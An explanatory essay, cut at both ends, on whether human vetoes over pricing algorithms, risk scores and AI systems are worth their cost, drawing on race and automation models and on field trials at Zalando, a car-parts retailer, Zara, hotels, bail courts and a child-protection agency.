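Suppose a firm makes 100,000 decisions a year and loses $7 on each review, as in the second row of the table. The veto costs it $700,000 a year. If the firm grows by reinvesting its profits and has $35 million of capital, the veto slows its growth by 2 percentage points a year. With $3.5 million of capital, it would slow growth by 20 points. We should therefore expect competition to act fastest on firms that make many decisions with little capital.

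Suppose firms with a veto grow more slowly than rivals without one, and the gap in annual growth rates stays constant. With continuous compounding, the ratio of the veto firms' total sales to their rivals' halves every 0.69/gap years. This is about 35 years for a gap of 2 percentage points and about 3.5 years for a gap of 20. If each group starts with half of the market, veto firms have 45% of it after ten years with the smaller gap, but only 12% with the larger one.

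Suppose that each rival also has a 5% chance of ruin every year because nobody stops its worst decisions, while firms with a veto have no such risk. If there are many rivals and they fail independently, about one in twenty disappears each year. This more than cancels a 2% growth advantage, and the veto firms' odds double about every 22 years instead of halving every 35. If the advantage is 20%, the odds still halve about every 4.7 years, and the rivals' yearly chance of ruin would have to be about 18% to stop the decline.

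Observers could easily miss the reversal in the 2% case. After 20 years, only about 36% of the original rivals survive, but each is about 49% larger than a veto firm that started at the same size. Anyone who compared the sizes of the surviving firms would conclude that a veto holds a firm back, even though the veto firms together have 65% of the market.

The reversal also depends on the assumption that a ruined firm's customers spread over all the remaining firms in proportion to size. If the customers all move to other firms without a veto, or if investors replace each failed firm with a new one that also lacks a veto, the ruin of individual rivals won't help the firms that keep a veto.

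### Failures that strike every rival at once

The calculation no longer holds if the rivals all fail together. Suppose they use the same AI system, and each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that ruins all of them. The average loss is the same as before, but in 19 years out of 20 there is no such fault and the rivals keep their full growth advantage.

There is a 60% chance that ten years pass without the fault. Until it occurs, firms gain the same competitive advantage from dropping the veto as they would if the risk did not exist. Firms that keep the veto may copy their rivals or go out of business before then. The fault takes 20 years to occur on average. With a growth gap of 20%, the sales of the firms that kept the veto would by then be less than 2% of their rivals'.

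When the failure does come, the veto firms benefit only if they escape it. A failure that also takes down the banks or power supply that every firm uses could shrink both groups by the same proportion, which would leave the odds unchanged. A government may also rescue a whole industry when it would have let a single company fail. Competition can therefore teach firms to avoid accidents that happen to one firm at a time, but it gives much weaker protection against accidents that happen to all of them. ("Systems that act faster than a person can intervene" covers real tail losses.)

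### Races in which one disaster harms everyone

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled an extreme version of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

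Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the losing team's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. On the other hand, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

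*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this is more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half as much enmity, both choose complete safety.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two hostile teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind can take few precautions without losing its lead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win.

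If we treat a human veto as one of the precautions, this model explains how teams could give it up even though they know a disaster would harm them too. But precautions in the model only slow a team down. In practice, a reviewer might find a fault early and save the team months of work, or a customer might pay more for a safer product. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out several refinements, such as uncertainty about safety levels and enmity that differs between teams. Their model fits a retailer like Zalando badly, since no retailer wins the whole market by being first. It fits AI laboratories better, if they believe that the first to build a very powerful system will dominate the rest.

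### Races in which firms copy each other

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which firms copy whichever behaviour has been more successful. Safe firms pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe firms pay nothing and move at a higher speed *v*, but a firm that is always unsafe has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The firms share a market in every round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize.

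When the prize is close and much larger than ordinary earnings, we can ignore everything else. Two safe firms each expect half of the prize. Two unsafe firms also split it, but they finish *v* times sooner, so their payoff per round is *v*(1 − *r*) times as large. Firms as a group are therefore better off being safe when

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

This isn't enough to make safety spread, because an unsafe firm that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Taking this into account, firms tend to copy the safe behaviour only when

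*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, firms copy each other's risk-taking and all end up worse off. With more than two firms in each race, the upper threshold rises because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe.

A speed advantage of only 2% gives an upper threshold of 67%. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, where a 5% yearly chance of ruin outweighed a 2% growth advantage, because a slightly faster firm gets only slightly more in a growing market but takes everything in a race for a single prize. The pessimists' argument is therefore much stronger for industries that resemble a race.

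When the prize is far away, ordinary earnings matter more, and safe behaviour usually spreads if setbacks are likely enough or if customers often discover unsafe products and refuse to use them. Han and colleagues conclude that society should encourage firms to take more risks in some of these long races. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews their later models, likewise warns that punishing all unsafe behaviour can suppress useful innovation.

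I would be careful with these recommendations, because the measure of welfare is the average payoff of the competing firms. It excludes harm to people outside the race, which is one of the main reasons to want a veto. Han and colleagues did examine setbacks that also harm rival firms. In long races, this shared damage made firms more willing to take risks, which is consistent with the problem of failures that strike every rival at once.

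Real people have also played a version of this game. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for one round. If the market is worth 4, precautions cost 1 and unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two safe firms earn 1 each and two unsafe firms 2 each. When a safe firm meets an unsafe one, the safe firm earns 0.6 and the unsafe firm 2.4.

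Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used these payoffs with 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. The player who made more progress won a prize of 100. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

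Neither preregistered prediction came true. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% were not significantly more careful than those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were further ahead chose the unsafe option less often when both sides had just played safe, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in the other (*p* = 0.113). The experiment supports the idea that rivals copy each other's risks. Participants risked only their own winnings, so it did not test how people behave when the damage falls on others.

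### Competition that automates too much

Firms can also automate more than is good for them without any race or natural selection. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving on wages, but those workers then spend less, and the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry.

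Suppose automating one task saves a firm *S* and reduces spending on the industry's products by *D*. With *N* identical firms, each bears only *D*/*N* of the loss it causes. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm then earns most by automating a share (*S* − *D*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, whatever its rivals do. But the firms' combined profit is highest at the lower share (*S* − *D*)/*k*.

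In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, so *S* is 70% of the wage. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn in the industry, so *D* is 35% of the wage. With seven firms and *k* equal to the wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although each would make more profit if all seven automated 35%. A monopolist would choose 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

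In this example, a tax on each automated task equal to 30% of the wage would bring the seven firms down to 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and giving workers shares in the company would narrow the gap without closing it, while a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change it. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it. More productive AI widens the gap, because every firm automates to take customers from the others and these gains cancel out.

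This makes the claim that control could disappear "even if nobody wants it" more plausible in one respect. Each firm in the model foresees the damage perfectly but still does best by causing it, and this happens without firms failing or copying each other.

However, the model is about losing jobs, which is different from losing a veto. The same incentive applies to reviewers, because a firm can also save their wages. But the AI in this model never makes a bad decision, so a veto would have nothing to prevent. The model also doesn't distinguish people who carry out tasks from people who can refuse or stop those tasks. A firm could automate 65% of its tasks and still leave a manager in charge of the AI system.

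The model covers one industry in one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think these simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is. They acknowledge, however, that the result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, in which case firms would automate too little. To test the theory, they suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. In March 2026 they wrote that displacement had not yet reached the scale needed for this pattern to appear.

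## Field experiments on overrides inside firms

To find out what its managers' overrides are worth, a firm can ignore some of them at random. The managers go on proposing changes as usual, and the firm compares the cases where it carried the changes out with those where it did not. Ordinary business records can't settle the question, because managers tend to override difficult cases, which might have gone badly anyway. Zalando ran this kind of trial on its prices, and an American retailer ran one on the car parts that its stores keep in stock. (Judges override algorithms too, but courts have no profits to compare, so "Comparisons of human overrides with the machine alone" covers them.)

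Such a trial measures part of the break-even condition in "Formal models of when a veto pays", namely the losses that overrides prevent minus the gains lost to false vetoes. It leaves out the managers' salaries, which the firm pays whether or not it carries out their changes. Overrides that have no effect on profit in the trial are therefore a net cost, unless the firm would employ the managers anyway for their other work.

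### Two pricing trials at Zalando

A product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products on average, so category managers override the software's price only for the few products where they think a lower price would do better. The products they repriced brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. This gap is weak evidence against the managers' judgment, because they may have chosen products that were already selling badly.

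Huelden and colleagues first ran a pilot on overrides that looked unpromising, so that blocking them would carry little commercial risk. They ranked the proposed overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the software's price, and kept the lower half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries, or about 125,000 combinations of product and country.

The researchers sorted the products into 5,593 clusters of similar items and assigned whole clusters at random. If similar products had been split between the two groups, a discounted pair of boots in one could have taken sales from an almost identical pair in the other, and the comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the discount. For 15 days, Zalando blocked every override in half of the clusters and let the managers' prices through in the rest. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

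Blocking the overrides raised prices by about a third. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because the base was small. With the overrides in force, one half of the sample would have made a loss on average. The increase applies only to these products, not to Zalando's total profit.

The second, much larger trial covered the whole assortment of 650,000 products in eight countries. Managers overrode prices for about 7% of the five million product-country combinations. For 13 days, Zalando blocked all overrides in the treatment group.

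| Change when Zalando blocked overrides | Pilot | Larger trial, all products | Larger trial, overridden products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −65% | −5.5% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −4% (not significant) | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | −4% (not significant) | −13% (not significant) |

The fall in revenue was clear only among the products that managers had tried to reprice. The effect on those products' profit is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 29% to a rise of 4%. The larger trial therefore gave no evidence that Zalando would earn more by abolishing overrides, and the firm might earn much less.

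### Predicting which overrides will pay

The two results are compatible because the pilot blocked only overrides that ranked low, while the larger trial blocked good and bad ones alike. Huelden and colleagues checked this by splitting the overridden products in the larger trial at the middle of the ranking. Blocking overrides raised profit by about 10% in the lower half, though this could be due to chance, and reduced it by a statistically significant 32% in the upper half. The pilot showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with blocking raising profit much less for the better-ranked overrides in that sample than for the worst.

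The pilot is thus evidence that Zalando earns more by blocking only the bad overrides than by allowing all of them, and the larger trial is evidence that this also earns more than blocking all of them. Estimates from the larger trial suggest that for every €100 of profit the overridden products earn when managers have full discretion, they would earn about €87 with no overrides and €105 with only the better half. The €5 advantage over full discretion is less certain than the €18 advantage over no overrides, because it depends on the 10% gain that could be due to chance. Zalando did not compare all three policies in a single trial.

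The size of the gain is also uncertain because the two trials had very different results for the lower half of the ranking. Blocking those overrides raised profit by 237% in one trial and by about 10% in the other. The overrides in the pilot had cut prices about twice as deeply as those in the other trial, so managers may have been using overrides differently at the time.

In the larger trial, blocking overrides raised prices by about 15% in both halves of the ranking, so the good overrides were not simply smaller than the bad ones. Huelden and colleagues suspect that bad overrides come mainly from overconfidence and from managers' habit of choosing one discount for every country. A price cut that clears unsold boots in Poland may lose profit in Sweden, where customers would have paid more. Discounts did vary more between countries when Zalando blocked overrides.

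Besides spotting new trends, managers can go beyond the limits that Zalando places on its pricing software. For example, the software is not allowed to change a price by more than a set amount in one week, but a manager can make a deeper cut if the software forecasts better results from it. This is how a manager's price can do better than the system's own price in the system's forecast.

If Zalando used the ranking to filter overrides, it would in effect give the software a veto over the managers' overrides. Managers would lose much of their own veto, even if the firm made more money. The filter should work well while the forecast is roughly right. If the forecast is wrong, perhaps because a style has suddenly gone out of fashion, the filter would tend to reject the overrides that would correct it. Zalando could limit this risk by letting through a random sample of low-ranked overrides and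 checking how they perform.

The pilot also shows how easily a firm can reduce a veto to a formality. For 15 days, the discounts that category managers proposed had no effect in half of the clusters, and the managers did not know that anything had changed.

Zalando later tested its sales-event tool against the older process, in which managers modified the regular system's discounts by hand. In 23 tests across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, Birr and colleagues found that the tool raised profit by about 6% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 11%) and made no clear difference to revenue. We can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the manual changes, because the firm replaced the forecasting model and the optimiser at the same time. The new tool is also an example of how a firm can move a human veto to a higher level without removing it. Managers had been adjusting discounts product by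 product, whereas with the new tool people choose how much future profit to give up for sales now.

### New products at a car-parts retailer

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides for a full year at a car-parts retailer, where buyers decide which parts each store stocks. The choice is hard because a car contains about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car has broken down will go elsewhere if the store doesn't have the part.

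The retailer built an algorithm that forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, and recommended which parts each store should drop. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

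Buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market and still growing. The overall result was negative because most car parts are for established or declining products, where the algorithm did better.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the difference comes from what the buyers and the algorithm could each know. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which gets parts from the same manufacturers that supply the retailer. So the buyers can ask a supplier how often dealers are already ordering the part. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers have these conversations all the time.

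As at Zalando, the retailer would probably do best by following some overrides and ignoring others. If, for example, new products account for a tenth of profit, overrides must have cut profit on the other products by about 9% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. If the retailer followed its buyers only on new products, it would then earn about 2.3% more than if it ignored them completely, instead of 5.77% less.

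This way of choosing overrides has an advantage over Zalando's ranking because the retailer can tell whether a product is new without using the algorithm. A fault in the algorithm would therefore not affect which of its recommendations people may reject. The rule is cruder, though, since a buyer may occasionally know something important about a brake pad that has been on sale for ten years.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports similar evidence from forecasting at another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when responding to pressure from stakeholders or to badly designed incentives. A veto can therefore lose money even when the person holding it has useful information, if that person's interests differ from the firm's.

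### Whether managers choose the right moments

Zara's experience suggests that managers often override an algorithm out of habit rather than because they know better, so a firm may need to filter their overrides. In a 2008 pilot, an algorithm for clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%. But after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used data from seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

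One manager in each country, with a small committee, decided the markdowns. Before Zara introduced the algorithm, these managers had watched how quickly stock was running out, and they kept doing so afterwards. The algorithm maximised revenue over the whole campaign, which sometimes meant selling more slowly at first. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to deviate from the recommended price for each extra week the stock would last, and 6.8% more likely for each extra price they had to set.

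Managers of franchised stores, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to follow the algorithm more often when they had more prices to set. Overwork can therefore lead to too many overrides or too few, depending on whether a tired manager relies on an old rule of thumb or on the algorithm.

According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, Zara managers who deviated more often from the algorithm's recommendations earned less revenue. This is weaker evidence than the results from Zalando and the car-parts retailer, because Zara did not block overrides at random. Managers whose stock was selling badly may have had more reason to deviate and less revenue to earn.

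Zara tried to get managers to follow the algorithm more often by changing what they saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the algorithm was maximising, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point for judging whether a figure was good. With both changes, franchise managers followed the algorithm about 56% of the time, up from 46%, and revenue rose, though managers could still refuse any recommendation. Better information can reduce the cost of a veto without restricting it, but a firm could also use a persuasive display to get managers to accept recommendations they ought to question.

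Managers may even override at the wrong times. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on a system that recommends when stores should reorder goods and how much, found that managers postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to order more than it advised. They departed from the system most when its forecasts were precise, and complied more when its forecasts were poor and their own judgement would have been most useful. The study calls this the "compliance trap". A likely reason is that managers trust themselves with easy decisions and turn to the system for hard ones.

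If this pattern is common, counting overrides could badly mislead a firm about the quality of its human oversight. A store's count might be high because a stubborn manager overrides a reliable system, or low because nobody questions an unreliable one.

Store managers can also have good reasons that the system ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) examined orders for 19,417 item-store combinations at a supermarket chain. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, and the study concluded that they improved on the automated system. The study was observational and covered five stores, so it can't measure the value of the changes as well as a trial could. Judging such overrides by sales alone can miss their benefits, because a manager who spreads deliveries over the week may be solving a problem that the forecast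 doesn't include, such as having too few people to unpack everything on a Saturday.

A person's judgement can also be useful after they stop making each decision. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) worked with a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They modelled each salesperson's own pricing and showed the salesperson the model's recommendations in real time. Profits rose, even though the model lacked some of the information the salesperson had, because it applied the same policy every day while the salesperson's judgement drifted over time. Some of what looks like valuable human discretion may therefore be a policy that a machine can copy, in which case the argument for keeping the person depends on what the copy leaves out.

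### The cost of waiting for a hotel manager

At Zalando the software's price takes effect unless somebody objects. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels where the old price stays until the manager acts. It uses data on millions of price recommendations that an outside company sent to the hotels, along with the prices the managers set and the bookings that followed.

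Managers changed the price of a given room type for a given date about once a month, while the recommendation changed four times as often. Accepting a recommendation took one click, but setting a different price took several screens. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation differed from the current price by more than 10%.

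Garcia and colleagues used these patterns to estimate how burdensome it is for managers to pay attention and what would happen if the algorithm set prices by itself. They measured the profit a hotel loses by charging the wrong price. Compared with never changing prices, the managers reduced this loss by only 1% to 3%. Full delegation to the algorithm would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel.

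This is striking because the managers potentially knew more than the algorithm. In the model, the best price depends partly on information that only the algorithm has and partly on information that only the manager can get. If the algorithm sets the price alone, the fraction of the loss that remains is

(σ*y*² + σ*z*²) / (σ*x*² + σ*y*² + σ*z*²),

where σ*x*² is the variation in the best price that the algorithm can detect, and σ*y*² and σ*z*² are the variation that only the manager can detect, with less and more effort respectively. At the hotel with the most to gain from delegation, this fraction is about 64%. The manager there could have detected almost two-thirds of what mattered, but the effort was so costly that an algorithm that knew only about a third would have done far better.

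About 80% of the estimated gain comes from changing prices more often, 10% from saving the effort of processing information, and 10% from removing a bias that human approval creates. The algorithm's supplier wants managers to act sooner, so it has a reason to exaggerate its recommended price changes. Garcia and colleagues estimated that when the best price moves by 10%, the recommendation moves by about 12%. Managers usually copy the recommendation exactly, so the exaggeration ends up in the price. A firm that requires approval may therefore get worse advice from its AI system, as well as slower decisions.

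No hotel actually delegated its pricing, so these figures are only as reliable as the model. In the model, delegation would be a mistake when managers have enough information and can easily act on it.

The estimates are evidence against requiring approval for every price, but much weaker evidence against vetoes in general. If the recommended price took effect automatically and the manager could replace it, the hotel should get most of the gain from speed and still be able to use what the manager knows. Some pricing companies already offer a compromise, in which the algorithm changes prices within a set range and a person must approve any price outside it.

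### Trials with language models

There appears to be no published field trial in which a firm randomly blocked human overrides of a language model. The closest work tests language models as advisers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment on whether advice from a language model raises market prices. Participants design their own pricing algorithms, and some of them can get this advice. In one version, the advice builds on the kind of warning against "price wars" that sellers of pricing software often give. Participants still make the final choice, so the experiment doesn't measure what a firm gains or loses by letting people overrule the model.

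*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes newer field experiments on AI in sales and customer service, including one on customer-support chats by Zhang and Narayandas (2025). These experiments test what happens when a firm adds AI help, not what happens when it removes a person's power to refuse that help.

A laboratory experiment with an ordinary pricing algorithm suggests that a veto may help a firm to automate, because staff are more willing to use a system they can overrule. Trials like Zalando's would miss this benefit. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, some participants could use the algorithm only by giving up control of their pricing for a whole period, while others could override it at any time. The share who used the algorithm ranged from 45% to 86%, and it was significantly higher among those who could override it. If the same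 is true in firms, one that removed the veto early might adopt AI more slowly than a rival that kept it.

Language models could change the results in either direction. An assistant that reads supplier emails might receive news of a new car part as early as the buyer does, which would remove the buyer's main advantage. But a language model can do many more kinds of task than a pricing algorithm, so it may be harder to forecast which of its decisions a person should overrule. Zalando could rank overrides because every decision was a price and it already had a forecast of profit at each price, whereas a firm has no comparable forecast for a contract clause or a reply to an angry customer.

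### From a two-week trial to a firm's survival

The Zalando trials were too short to show all the consequences of blocking an override. Blocking reduced sales in the pilot by 65%, which left Zalando with stock it still had to sell. If it later had to discount that stock more deeply, it would have lost some of the extra profit after the trial ended. Managers often lower prices to deal with overstocking, so a two-week measure of profit may be unfair to them.

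People may also need longer than two weeks to learn how to use a veto. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that gave its local managers authority over prices. The managers didn't use it until two months into the experiment.

Rare accidents are an even bigger problem for short trials. A fault that happens once a year on average has only about a 3.5% chance of occurring in 13 days. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an incident in which automatic pricing set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. If overrides prevent one such accident every few years, almost any trial of this length will undervalue them. The year-long car-parts trial was more likely to include a rare fault, but wrongly dropping a slow-selling part would not ruin a retailer.

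Profit also doesn't measure the effect on customers. The overrides that Zalando blocked were all price cuts, so customers paid more without them. Even the overrides that lost the firm money were good for people buying boots.

None of these trials could measure whether a veto affects a firm's survival, because the treatment and control groups belonged to the same firm. But we can roughly estimate the competitive pressure their results imply. Suppose a retailer would earn 10% a year on its capital without overrides, reinvests all of it, and loses 5.77% of its profit because of them, as in the car-parts trial. It would grow by about 9.4% a year instead of 10%, and its sales would take about 130 years to halve relative to those of a rival without overrides. Overrides could disappear much faster if retailers copied the rival, but a retailer that looked at the results in detail would have a reason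 to keep them on new products.

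## Comparisons of human overrides with the machine alone

Courts and welfare agencies also let people overrule algorithms, but no competitor will take over their work if the overrides are bad. A veto that makes decisions worse can therefore last for decades. These bodies keep records of thousands of similar decisions, which researchers can use to find out whether letting people overrule the algorithm improves decisions.

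Many studies only compare people who have a machine's advice with people who don't. To measure the value of a veto, we have to compare the decisions a person and a machine make together against those the machine makes alone.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 decisions on whether to release defendants before trial, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest. It recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest and releasing everyone else. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

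By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or the police arrest them again. But a judge can reduce misconduct just by jailing more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

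Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If Δ is positive, the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because it would have released some people whom they kept in jail, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Depending on what we assume about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

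The researchers narrowed this range by comparing judges on the same shift, who see similar defendants because the court assigns cases among them almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, while others release fewer. For each score, the researchers plotted each judge's rate of defendant misconduct against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score went free, as they would if the algorithm used that score as its cutoff.

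They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (standard error about 6 percentage points). On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points). The main result doesn't depend heavily on extending the lines. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and made the best and worst assumptions about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

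The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, probably not just by luck, because judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best ones reliably, so the researchers compared a group of likely high performers with the rest.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated its inputs in much the same way. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did well, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

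The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put much more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither is a strong predictor of risk. They also overreacted to recent events. In the four shifts after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

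Judges get little feedback that would help them correct such habits. A judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but if she detains someone harmless, nothing that happens later will show that she was wrong. The same lack of outcomes for detained defendants made the study difficult.

Judges may also use the veto to avoid blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a later study of judges who faced partisan elections, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and suggests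 that the recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision.

On the study's evidence, this court would probably have less misconduct if it abolished overrides, and even less if it kept them only for the best tenth of its judges. It would need years of records to identify those judges.

### Child protection workers

In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month randomised trial there with 4,681 children. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Workers were free to ignore the score.

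Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the tool, even though those teams investigated no more families overall. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The tool also cut the share of children in the worst 1% of this index by about 60%. This result is relevant to tail losses, but it needs confirmation because the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

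The teams considered more than the score when deciding which children to investigate. The algorithm relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and had no access to the new report, which the workers heard read aloud. It could therefore give a low score to a child with no history despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, or a high score to a child with a long history when the new call described nothing that the law counts as abuse. Teams with the tool talked more about custody, other children in the family and recent changes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved them the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new report.

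This is good evidence that the tool helped the workers, but the evidence that the workers improved on the tool is weaker, because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the tool did better than the algorithm under any realistic assumption about how much an investigation helps, but the difference in harm to children was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would have picked significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did, and there was no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children more.

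The algorithm was also a weak baseline, since its designers built it to assist people. It predicted who would enter foster care, not who would benefit from a visit. A language model that could read the new report might reduce the workers' advantage.

Both the workers and the bail judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but most of the judges used it badly. Perhaps the workers did better because they discussed each case as a group, whereas a bail judge usually decided alone from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Nobody has varied these conditions in an experiment, so we can't tell which mattered.

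### When the person is better than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so most of the experiments tested something close to a veto.

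The comparison across tasks uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). This gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A veto usually involves a choice among fixed options, such as whether to approve a price or release a defendant.

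The result depended more on whether the person or the AI system was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout for different tasks, with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI system, which was worse than the AI system alone. In classifying bird pictures, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI system, which was better than either alone.

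A simple identity helps to explain the difference:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the machine + corrections − false vetoes,

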